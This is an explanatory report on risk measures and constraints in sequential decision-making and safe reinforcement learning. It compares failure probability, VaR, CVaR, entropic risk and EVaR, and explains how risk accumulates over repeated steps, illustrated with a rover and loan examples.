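# Measuring and limiting the degree of risk in sequential decisions

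## What is a sequential decision, and what does it mean to limit its risk?

In a sequential decision problem, an agent (whatever makes the choices) chooses repeatedly, and each choice helps determine the situation it faces next. Examples include steering a car, running a chemical plant, managing an investment fund and treating a patient over several months. The mathematics grew out of operations research in the 1950s. Economists and control engineers now use it, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses the rewards it receives to improve its behaviour.

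The behaviour with the best average outcome often has some chance of ending very badly. One response is to measure that danger and rule out whatever exceeds a limit. The degree of risk of an action, gamble or policy is the number that a chosen measure assigns to its riskiness, and the risk limit is the highest degree of risk that the decision-maker allows. This report uses "degree of risk" as an ordinary phrase, because the word "risk" has no settled meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and concluded that the field had no general definition of risk.

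### States, actions and policies

Suppose a rover has to drive ten legs across rough ground. On each leg it can take the safe way, which earns 1 point, or the short way, which earns 3 points but has a 1% chance of crashing the rover. A crash ends the run, and the rover earns nothing for that leg but keeps the points from earlier legs. Its operators set a risk limit of 5% for the whole run, which means the probability of a crash anywhere in the ten legs must not exceed 5%.

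A state describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what may happen next. For the rover, that is the number of legs it has completed and whether it has crashed. An action is a choice available in a state, here the safe way or the short way. A run, often called an "episode" in the literature, is one pass from the starting state to the end. The return is the total reward collected over a run, so a rover that always goes the safe way has a return of 10. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each state. "Always go the safe way" is a policy, and so is "go the short way on the first leg and the safe way afterwards". With two choices on each of ten legs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, not counting those that involve choosing at random.

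A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and the known probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. For example, the short way on leg seven carries a 1% chance of a crash whether the rover took the short way on all six earlier legs or on none of them. If rough ground wore down the rover's wheels, the assumption would fail unless the state included the wear.

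Because outcomes are random, a policy has a whole spread of possible returns, and the usual aim is the highest average. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write the return as

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the rover γ is 1, so a point on the last leg is worth as much as a point on the first.

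A failure state is a state that the agent must not enter, such as a crash or bankruptcy. Geibel and Wysotzki call these "error states" and assume that a run ends when the agent reaches one.

### Three sources of doubt

Real engineers have to estimate figures like the rover's 1%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice or coins that everyone supposes to be fair. Treating a probability as known is a simplification. It is easier to defend for a component with a long, well-documented record of use than for a new type of component whose failure rate experts have had to guess.

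Economists distinguish between risk, ambiguity and misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) defines all three, using definitions that go back to *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016). Risk, in the economists' narrow sense, is doubt about the outcome when the decision-maker works with a single, fully specified set of probabilities. Ambiguity is doubt about which of several sets of probabilities is correct, assuming one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that none of them is correct.

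So far, the rover example has involved only chance outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose instead that the operators do not know whether the ground is gravel or sand, and that the short way crashes the rover 1% of the time on gravel but 4% of the time on sand. They face ambiguity because they do not know which probability applies. The standard illustration, introduced by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. These people seem to prefer betting on chances they know, which Formenti regards as defensible when the stakes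 are high.

Evidence can reduce this kind of doubt. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as learning that reduces ambiguity to risk. With enough test drives, for example, the operators would know whether they were on gravel or sand. Evidence is less likely to help in one-off situations. Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in a 1921 passage quoted in *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020). He thought that probabilities were usually missing because the situation was too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases that could be counted.

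Misspecification is harder to deal with, because the danger is not on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from safety engineering, in which three safety valves stand in one factory hall and each fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But a single fire can destroy all three, or a single maintenance mistake can damage them. The figure for each valve may be accurate while the combined figure is far too low, and testing the valves one at a time would not reveal the error.

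*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a decision rule that allows for this. The rule judges each option by a pessimistic calculation over all possible probability models, including those nobody put forward, and penalizes a model more the further it is from the ones the decision-maker takes seriously. The size of the penalty is a delicate choice. Hansen and Marinacci warn that a decision-maker who allows for too many ways a model could be wrong may be left with little of value to say about the decision.

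### The probability of ever failing

The simplest formal degree of risk belongs to the setting with known probabilities. Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a policy π, starting from state x, as the probability that the run ever reaches a failure state:

ρ(x) = P(xᵢ ∈ Φ for some i, given x₀ = x)

Here Φ is the set of failure states, and x₀, x₁, x₂, … are the states the run passes through under π. The task is to find the policy with the highest average return among those with ρ(x) ≤ ω, where ω is the risk limit. For the rover, ω is 0.05.

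This number does not include the return. Suppose the rover goes the short way nine times without trouble and crashes on the tenth leg. It finishes with 27 points, while a rover that went the safe way throughout and arrived intact finishes with 10, so the run that ended in a crash is better by return. Geibel and Wysotzki want to keep the two quantities separate for this reason. In their example of a chemical plant that may explode, the return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the yield to also reflect the harm from an explosion when human lives are at stake. A measure of how widely returns vary is also not an adequate substitute for the risk number. In a small test problem of theirs, a policy that headed for the failure states as fast as possible had returns no more variable than those of a policy that headed for the goal.

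They do not ask for the least possible risk, either. The test problem was a grid of 36 squares with two goals and with failure states along two edges. One goal was right beside the failure states, and each move went astray with probability 0.21. The policy with the lowest risk had an average return of 0.442. The policy with the highest return averaged 0.46, but its risk exceeded their limit of 0.13 from two of the squares. Minimizing risk therefore reduced the return by about 4% in this problem. The reduction could be far larger in other problems, and if even the lowest-risk policy exceeds the limit, no permitted policy exists.

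The same paper makes this degree of risk easier to work with by assigning a cost of 1 when a run fails and 0 otherwise. Since failure ends the run, the total cost is either 0 or 1, and its average over many runs equals the probability of failure. Standard methods for MDPs can therefore limit that probability by limiting the average total cost. However, the average equals the probability only if the cost is undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure ten steps ahead counts as only 0.35 of a failure, so a policy could meet the limit on discounted cost while its actual probability of failure exceeds it.

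### Limits and penalties

An alternative is to subtract a large number of points for a crash and let the agent maximise what remains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the general form of this as maximising E(R) − βω, where E(R) is the average return, ω now stands for the measure of risk (not for the limit) and β is the weight given to it. The survey distinguishes this from the constrained criterion, which maximises E(R) over only those policies that satisfy a bound.

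Geibel and Wysotzki object to the penalty because it leaves the probability of failure unknown. Whether the rover's operators deduct 50 points for a crash or 500, they still have to work out what the rover will do before they can say how often it will crash. A limit caps the probability of a crash directly, without setting how many points a crash should lose. For some problems, there is a penalty that produces the same policy as the limit, but someone has to find it, and it will be different if the rewards or the terrain change.

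García and Fernández point out that the threshold for a limit is hard to choose well and can easily be too permissive or too strict. For some purposes, a penalty is adequate. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. It recommends softer treatment during training in simulation or where the system can recover, as when a vehicle briefly exceeds its intended speed.

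### Forms of guarantee

"The rover stays within its limit" can mean several things, and safety claims about real systems are hard to compare unless we know which one their makers intend. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven mathematical versions. Most of them require that something never happen, that it stay low on average, or that its probability not exceed a stated value. A stated confidence is separate from these and describes how well anyone knows the probabilities. A penalty by itself ensures none of these, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks it at the lowest level, where the designer only encourages the system to respect a constraint.

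Mathematically, "never" breaking a constraint means satisfying it with probability 1. The constraint can apply to each step (the car is never too close to the one in front) or to a total over the run. For the rover, a rule against any crash would forbid the short way on every leg. In physical systems, the guarantee is only as reliable as the model behind it. The 2025 review notes this need for accurate models and adds that hard constraints tend to make a system overcautious.

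An expected-cost constraint requires the average total cost over many runs to stay at or below a set limit. This is the most popular version, largely because it has the same mathematical form as the return, but it allows individual runs to go far over the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem where one action earns a point and does one unit of damage each time, and the other does neither. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy takes the harmful action five times and stops. If damage only has to average at most 5, the best policy takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 at each step. One run in six then ends with no damage, while about 13% of runs end with more than twice the permitted average.

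A chance constraint requires the probability of failure over a run to be at most a stated number. The rover's 5% limit is a chance constraint, and so is the requirement in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a robot remain in a safe set for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. As Geibel and Wysotzki's device shows, a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on the average number of failures when failure ends the run. The two can differ if the run continues after a failure. For example, a robot that strays into a forbidden area in 2% of its runs, and stays there for ten steps each time, has a 2% chance of violation but an average of 0.2 forbidden steps per run. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any violation is never more than the average number of violations. Keeping the average below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability below 5%,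 but it may also rule out policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

All of these take the probabilities as given. If the rover's operators have only estimated the chance of a crash from test drives, they may have been lucky, so they should also state how confident they are in the estimate. In the statement "With 95% confidence, the probability of a crash is at most 5%", the 5% describes the rover, and the 95% is how often a statistical procedure of that kind gives a true bound. García and Fernández describe a similar two-part constraint, in which the average return is itself uncertain and must reach a stated level with probability at least 1 − ε. This kind of confidence accounts for bad luck in the sample, but not for differences between the test and the mission, such as testing on gravel and then driving on sand.

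## What number should stand for the risk of a gamble?

A rover either crashes or does not, so the probability of a crash is a natural measure of its risk. Financial losses, damage and delays vary in size, so their risk also depends on how bad the bad cases are. Several measures reduce the spread of possible results to one number, for either a single gamble or the returns of a complete run. In the formulas below, L is the loss (a negative L is a gain), E is the average and α is a small probability such as 5%.

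Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, give an example in which the choice of measure settles the choice of plan. An agent can invest in protection and then operate cautiously, or skip the protection and operate aggressively. The cautious plan returns 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 with probability 0.01. The aggressive plan returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The mean returns are

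cautious: 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−110) = 18.7

aggressive: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−100) = 26

An agent that looks only at the mean therefore takes the aggressive plan, with its one chance in ten of losing 100.

### Variance and the probability of loss

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, Var(L) = E[(L − E[L])²], and its square root is the standard deviation, which is about 13 for the cautious plan and 42 for the aggressive one. In this case, the plan with the frequent disasters does have the higher standard deviation.

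Variance counts surprisingly good results as risk, just like surprisingly bad ones. Consider a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100. It cannot lose money, but its standard deviation is about 10. If risk is measured as the mean loss plus the standard deviation, the ticket has a mean loss of −1 and a risk of about 9, while having no ticket has a risk of 0. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, call such measures economically meaningless because they can rate one gamble as riskier than another even when the first never does worse.

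Variance can also be lowest when ruin is most likely. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a gambler who bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin and has to stop at zero. Over three tosses, a gambler who starts with $1 goes bankrupt with probability 5/8, and the variance of the final sum is 2. One who starts with $4 cannot go bankrupt, but the variance is 3.

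The probability of loss, P(L > 0), avoids both problems. It is 1% for the cautious plan and 10% for the aggressive one. But it does not depend on the size of the loss, and would still be 10% if the aggressive plan lost 100,000 instead of 100.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a gamble exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(L) = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α

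When α = 5%, people call this VaR "at the 95% level". Many papers call the 95% a confidence level, but not in the statistical sense introduced earlier. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, since VaR is at most c exactly when the probability of losing more than c is at most α. In finance, VaR is the smallest reserve a firm can hold so that its money runs out with probability at most α. Föllmer and Weber (2015) described it as the industry standard in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*.

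VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. The aggressive plan's disaster has a probability of exactly 10%, so it falls just outside the calculation at the 90% level, and the plan's VaR is −40, a gain of 40. The cautious plan's VaR is −20, so the aggressive plan is safer by this measure. At the 91% level, the aggressive plan's VaR jumps to 100.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called "expected shortfall" or "average value at risk", is the average over the worst fraction α of cases. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) compare it with VaR, using the worst 5% of cases as an example. VaR is the least that the holder loses in those cases, while CVaR is the average loss. They find it strange that financial firms usually ask about the least loss rather than the average.

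To work out CVaR at 10% for the cautious plan, take the worst 10% of cases. The disaster fills 1% and ordinary results fill the other 9%:

(0.01 × (−110) + 0.09 × 20) / 0.10 = 7

For the aggressive plan, the worst 10% of outcomes are all disasters, so its CVaR is −100. CVaR here is an average of returns, so lower is worse. By this measure, the cautious plan is far better, despite its lower mean. Mirzanejad and colleagues also describe a charge of 5 for the protection, which their table of total returns leaves out. Subtracting it would give the cautious plan a mean of 13.7 and a CVaR of 2, and the two measures would still rank the plans differently.

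CVaR favours the cautious plan only when the fraction is between about 1.1% and 63.5%. Above that range, the aggressive plan's good results outweigh its disasters. Below it, only the very worst cases count, and the aggressive plan's −100 is better than the cautious plan's −110. Someone who chose a fraction of 1% to be especially careful would therefore select the plan that fails ten times as often.

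CVaR depends only on the worst cases. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti illustrate this by taking a normally distributed loss and reducing it by a fixed amount, however large, whenever it is below VaR. The new gamble is never worse and usually much better, but its VaR and CVaR are unchanged.

### What a sensible measure should satisfy

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure with all four "coherent". For a measure ρ applied to losses, they are:

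- Monotonicity: if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every circumstance, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). A gamble that never loses more than another cannot be riskier. The free lottery ticket shows that mean plus standard deviation fails this.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c. A certain extra loss of 10 raises the risk by exactly 10, so the number can serve as an amount of money to hold in reserve.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for any k ≥ 0. Doubling every stake doubles the risk.
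- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). Two gambles together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

Acerbi and Tasche defend subadditivity with the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital to cover their own risk. Without subadditivity, a regulator could not conclude from this that the whole bank holds enough.

VaR breaks this axiom. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. At the 95% level each loan has a VaR of 0, because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. For the pair, the probabilities are

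no loss: 0.96² = 92.16%

a loss of 100: 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68%

a loss of 200: 0.04² = 0.16%

The chance of no loss is now below 95%, so VaR is 100, while the VaRs of the separate loans add up to 0. A bank that limits VaR could approve each loan as riskless but reject the two together. The limit could also lead the bank to put all its money in one loan of 200 with a 4% chance of default, which again has a VaR of 0, rather than split it between two independent loans of 100.

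CVaR at the same level counts the worst 5% of cases. For one loan, 4% of cases lose 100 and the remaining 1% lose nothing, which gives (0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, 0.16% of cases lose 200 and the remaining 4.84% lose 100:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

That is well below 80 + 80 = 160, so spreading the money reduces risk as measured by CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche have a short proof that the CVaR of a pair never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios, and consider the 50 in which the pair does worst. Each loan's average loss in those 50 is at most its average loss in its own worst 50. The pair's average loss over its worst 50 is therefore at most the sum of the two loans' averages over their own worst 50.

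Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe CVaR as the average loss given that the loss is at least VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when individual losses have positive probability, as they do here. For one of the loans, VaR is 0, so "at least VaR" covers every case and the average is only 4. For the pair, the same calculation gives about 102, far more than 4 + 4. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that averaging over exactly the worst fraction α of cases fixes this, splitting an outcome where necessary, as the calculation of 80 did. Computed this way, CVaR also changes continuously with α, whereas VaR jumped between the 90% and 91% levels.

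People disagree about how strictly to apply the axioms. Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure. Föllmer and Weber accept the case for rewarding diversification but doubt positive homogeneity, which implies that an acceptable gamble stays acceptable at any multiple of its stakes. They prefer the wider class of convex measures, in which the risk of a weighted average of two positions is at most the same weighted average of their risks. Convex measures seem better for any agent with limited resources, since a loss twice as large can be much more than twice as harmful.

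### CVaR as a worst case over distorted probabilities

There is another way to arrive at CVaR. Suppose an opponent may rewrite the probabilities of a gamble before the agent takes it, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. CVaR is the average loss under the most damaging rewrite:

CVaR(L) = the maximum of E_Q[L] over all probabilities Q with Q ≤ P/α

where P is the original set of probabilities. With α = 10%, the opponent can multiply by up to ten. In the cautious plan, the disaster goes from 1% to 10%, and the mean becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−110) = 7. In the aggressive plan, it goes from 10% to 100%, and the mean becomes −100. These are the same figures as before.

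CVaR is therefore also useful to people who do not fully trust their probabilities. The cautious plan returns at least 7 on average even if its disaster is ten times as likely as estimated. Föllmer and Weber explain that, under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is a worst-case average over some set of probability models, and the measures differ in which models they include.

Distortion measures reweight outcomes by their rank. Mirzanejad and colleagues list the possible returns from best to worst, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, write Cᵢ for the total probability of the first i, and compute

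ρ(X) = Σ xᵢ [φ(Cᵢ) − φ(Cᵢ₋₁)]

where φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. Setting φ(p) = p gives the ordinary mean. CVaR comes from a φ that stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1, so only the worst cases get any weight. With φ(p) = p², every outcome gets some weight and the worse ones get more than their share. This amounts to running the plan twice and averaging the worse of the two results. The cautious plan then scores 17.4 and the aggressive plan 13.4.

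Spectral measures are the distortion measures that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. They are also mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, and CVaR itself is the simplest one. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) limits spectral measures of the costs that simulated robots incur, instead of limiting the average. Spectral measures are flexible, but someone has to choose and justify a whole curve of weights.

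### Entropic risk

Economists usually model caution with a utility function u, which assigns a value to each amount of money, and assume that people maximise average utility. Entropic risk corresponds to one particular function, u(x) = −e^(−γx), where x is the return and γ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The measure is

e_γ(L) = (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)]

The certain amount c that is exactly as good as the gamble satisfies −e^(−γc) = E[−e^(−γx)]. Since L = −x, taking logarithms gives c = −e_γ(L). Minimising entropic risk is therefore the same as maximising the average utility E[−e^(−γx)].

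The function has constant absolute risk aversion, so the ratio −u″(x)/u′(x), the standard measure of caution about small bets, equals γ at every level of wealth. Giving the agent an extra sum w multiplies all its utilities by e^(−γw), which cannot change their order. A person with 1,000 and a person with 1,000,000 who have the same γ would make the same choice about a bet that could lose 900. Choices based on entropic risk thus do not depend on wealth, which is hard to accept when the bet could ruin one person and not the other.

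When γ is close to zero, entropic risk is close to the mean loss, and as γ grows it approaches the worst possible loss. For the two plans, γ = 0.001 gives certain equivalents of 18.6 (cautious) and 25.1 (aggressive), and γ = 0.01 gives 17.4 and 13.3, so the preferred plan switches from aggressive to cautious between those values. γ also depends on units, so an analyst who moves from dollars to cents has to divide it by 100 to keep the same preferences.

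Entropic risk is convex but not coherent. With γ = 0.01, one of the loans above has an entropic risk of 6.6. Two independent loans have exactly twice that risk (13.3, doubled before rounding), because the entropic risks of independent gambles add. A single loan of 200 has a risk of 22.8, so doubling a stake more than doubles the risk. This violates positive homogeneity but fits Föllmer and Weber's objection to that axiom.

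Suppose the opponent from the previous section can now choose any probabilities, but a penalty is subtracted from the average loss it causes. The penalty is 1/γ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. Entropic risk is the largest value the opponent can reach after this subtraction. CVaR and entropic risk also both belong to a family called the optimized certainty equivalents. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses this family to treat the two together. Each member of the family values an uncertain income by finding the best way to split it into a certain amount taken now and an uncertain remainder.

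### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, combines the exponential function with a tail probability. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in 2011. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives it from Chernoff's inequality, which for losses reads

P(L ≥ t) ≤ E[e^(γL)] e^(−γt) for every γ > 0

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives a number that VaR cannot exceed. Each γ gives a different number, and EVaR is the lowest bound they yield:

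EVaR(L) = the infimum over γ > 0 of (1/γ) ln(E[e^(γL)] / α)

EVaR can also be written as entropic risk plus ln(1/α)/γ, with γ chosen to minimize the total. It is coherent and at least as large as CVaR, which is at least as large as VaR. The opponent now has a fixed limit of ln(1/α) on the relative entropy.

For the loans, with α = 5% and γ = 0.01, the measures give:

| Measure | One loan of 100 | Two independent loans of 100 | One loan of 200 |
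|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |
| EVaR | 97.1 | 132.0 | 194.2 |
| Entropic risk | 6.6 | 13.3 | 22.8 |

EVaR can give rare disasters much more weight than CVaR does. At 10%, the cautious plan has an EVaR of −63 and a CVaR of 7, because under EVaR the opponent can use its allowance to raise the chance of disaster from 1% to about 64%. The aggressive plan scores −100 on both measures.

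Unlike CVaR, EVaR usually changes when outcomes outside the worst cases improve. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti show that there are exceptions, although Ahmadi and colleagues describe EVaR as strictly monotone, which would mean that every improvement changes it. If the worst outcome has a probability of α or more, EVaR equals that outcome. Raising the aggressive plan's good return from 40 to 4,000 would leave its EVaR at 10% unchanged.

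### Choosing a measure

If losses follow a normal distribution, the choice of measure matters less, because each one is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. With α = 5%, that number is 1.64 for VaR, 2.06 for CVaR and 2.45 for EVaR. Variance is then an adequate summary, and the decision-maker only has to choose how many standard deviations to allow for. The losses from the two plans and the loans are far from normal, as are the losses in most problems with a small chance of disaster.

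The probability of failure suits cases where all failures are about equally bad, as when any crash ends the mission. VaR suits cases where only a threshold matters, such as whether a reserve runs out. VaR also has a statistical advantage that its critics tend to overlook. Föllmer and Weber note that small changes in the data on extreme losses have little effect on VaR, while CVaR is sensitive to them by design. With 1,000 recorded runs, CVaR at 1% is the average of the ten worst, so one freak result can change it a lot.

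CVaR is the natural choice when the size of a disaster matters and there are enough data, or a good enough model, to estimate it. Di Castro and colleagues argue that even CVaR is unsuitable for their gambler, and that useful measures need not be coherent. Their objection depends on judging each outcome by its distance from the expected one, which gives the gambler with $4 more to lose. If outcomes are judged by the money left at the end, CVaR ranks the gamblers correctly, because the one with $1 may be left with nothing and the one with $4 always keeps at least $1. Before choosing a measure, it helps to check that the quantity it is applied to gets worse as the danger grows.

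Entropic risk suits problems in which a total builds up from many independent parts and the stakes are small compared with the agent's wealth. Where wealth matters, Foster and Hart's index of riskiness is based on the wealth at which a gamble becomes acceptable, and Aumann and Serrano's on the level of risk aversion at which it does. EVaR suits users who want a cautious upper bound on the other tail measures, and *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) presents it alongside them for planning and control. It is also convenient for large calculations. The standard method for choosing portfolios with CVaR needs more variables as the number of data points grows, but Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti's method for EVaR does not. Entropic risk and EVaR are both infinite if very large losses are too common for E[e^(γL)] to be finite at any γ > 0, as with the heavy-tailed distributions often fitted to insurance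 claims. CVaR can still be finite in such cases, as long as the average loss is.

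## What happens when small risks are taken again and again?

People often set risk limits one decision at a time. A 1% chance of a crash may look acceptable on a single leg of a rover's journey, but the operators care about the whole journey, and over ten such legs the risk is much larger than 1%.

### How risk accumulates

Suppose each step fails with probability p, given that the run has got that far. The chance of surviving one step is 1 − p and the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

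P(failure within n steps) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rover that takes the short way on all ten legs, with a 1% chance of crashing on each, crashes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%, nearly twice its limit. The risk is 4.9% for five short legs and 5.9% for six, so the rover can take at most five without exceeding the limit.

A simpler estimate is np, which is 10% here. It is slightly too high because it counts the full 1% for every leg, even though a rover that has crashed never reaches the later ones. The true total is 1% + 0.99% + 0.98% and so on. The difference hardly matters when the total risk is small, but for 200 short legs np would be 200%, while the true figure is 86.6%.

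Unlike the formula, the bound np holds even when the steps are not independent. Suppose the operators think gravel and sand equally likely, with crash rates of 1% and 4% per short leg. Putting the average rate of 2.5% into the formula gives 22.4% for ten legs. The correct figure is lower, at 21.5% (the average of 9.6% on gravel and 33.5% on sand), because a rover that has survived several short legs is probably on gravel. The bound np gives 25%, which is safely above the correct figure. If the steps have different risks, the sum of those risks is also a bound.

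If every step carries the same risk p of failure, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so failure is certain over an unlimited number of steps. At a risk of 1% per step, failure is more likely than not after 69 steps. At one in a million, this takes about 693,000 steps, which a system that makes one decision per second would reach in eight days.

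An agent can keep taking risks forever without making failure certain if the risks shrink fast enough. If it takes a 2.5% risk on the first step, 1.25% on the second, and half as much each time after that, its chance of ever failing stays below 5%, because the risks add up to 5%. If the risks shrink more slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which still goes to zero. The sum of the risks has to be finite to avoid certain failure, and a sum of at most 5% is enough to meet a 5% limit.

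### The renewal error

Suppose the rover plans to take its five short legs first and then five safe ones, which carries a risk of 4.9%. After surviving the first leg, it plans again with a new 5% risk limit, which allows five short legs from leg two onwards. It repeats this after every leg, and by leg six the five remaining legs can all be short. The rover therefore takes all ten short legs and has a 9.6% chance of crashing, although none of its plans had a risk above 4.9%.

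The mistake is easy to miss because each calculation is correct. A rover that has survived five legs really does face only a 4.9% risk on the other five. But the operators' limit applied to the whole run as seen from the start, and most of that allowance has gone. After five short legs, the remaining legs may carry a risk of about 0.1%, which is too little for a sixth. However the operators divide the 5% between legs, they have to keep counting the risk of the legs already taken. (Whether it is rational to care about a danger that has passed is a separate question.)

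Whether the error does any harm depends on the order of the legs. A rover that plans its safe legs first can renew its allowance after each of them and still end up with five short legs. On a journey with no last leg, a rover that takes short legs first and keeps renewing its allowance will continue taking them until it crashes, which is certain to happen eventually. Risk also accumulates across missions. If the limit is 5% per mission, the chance of at least one crash in 100 missions is up to 99.4%.

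### A critical level of wealth

The rover faces the same danger on each leg, however well the earlier legs went. But when an agent gambles with money, its winnings build up a reserve against later losses, so it can accept favourable gambles forever without being certain to go broke, provided none is too large for its wealth at the time.

Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, give each gamble g a critical wealth R, below which it is risky to accept. R is the solution of

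E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0

The gamble must be favourable on average and have some chance of a loss. For an even chance of winning 120 or losing 100, the equation becomes (1 + 120/R)(1 − 100/R) = 1, which gives R = 600. At a wealth of 600, a win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 5/6, so a win and a loss together leave the agent back at 600. At a wealth of 200, the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.5, so one of each leaves only 160. If an agent kept taking gambles of this relative size, its wealth would dwindle towards zero, even though every gamble was favourable on average.

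R depends only on the gamble, not on the tastes of the person considering it. Since the equation involves only the ratio g/R, doubling the stakes doubles R. Foster and Hart (2013) later derived the same measure from four axioms.

Foster and Hart's theorem is that an agent who refuses every gamble whose R exceeds its current wealth will, with probability 1, avoid bankruptcy, defined as wealth tending to zero in the long run. The original theorem covered only gambles that have finitely many outcomes and are multiples of a finite set of basic gambles. Riedel and Hellmann (2018), in *The Foster–Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles*, removed both restrictions. In their version, the agent knows the odds of each gamble given everything that has happened so far. Each gamble must be favourable on those odds, the possible gains must have a common bound with a finite average, and the largest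 possible loss must always be at least some fixed positive amount.

The proof uses the logarithm of wealth. When the agent accepts a gamble, its wealth is at least R, so the average change in log wealth is zero or more. When it refuses, log wealth doesn't change. Log wealth is therefore a submartingale, a process whose average next value is never below its present value. By a standard theorem, a submartingale whose upward jumps are not too large either settles at a finite value or eventually exceeds every level. Wealth could tend to zero only if log wealth went to minus infinity, which is impossible in either case.

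The theorem rules out sinking to zero for good, but not a fall that would close a real business. An agent with 600 that takes the gamble and loses has 500, and must refuse the same gamble from then on. If nobody offers it anything smaller, it stays at 500 forever. Suppose instead that it can always find a copy of the gamble scaled to exactly its critical size, as the original theorem allows. Its log wealth then moves up or down by the same amount with equal probability. Such a random walk eventually falls below any given level, and later recovers.

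For many continuous gambles, the equation for R has no solution. Riedel and Hellmann's example is a gamble whose result is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and 200. Even at a wealth of 100, the average change in log wealth is positive (log 3 − 1, or about 0.1). They approximate the gamble by discrete ones on ever finer grids and find that R approaches 100, the largest possible loss, so they define the riskiness as 100. An even chance of exactly 200 or −100 has an R of 200 (their paper prints 2,000, but the equation gives 200). The continuous gamble needs less wealth because losses close to 100 are rare. Riedel and Hellmann also show that the measure is not time-consistent, since it can rate one gamble as less risky than another today even though it is certain to rate that gamble as the riskier one tomorrow.

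### The Aumann–Serrano index

Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano's index, published in 2008, starts from risk aversion. The index S of a gamble is the solution of

E[e^(−g/S)] = 1

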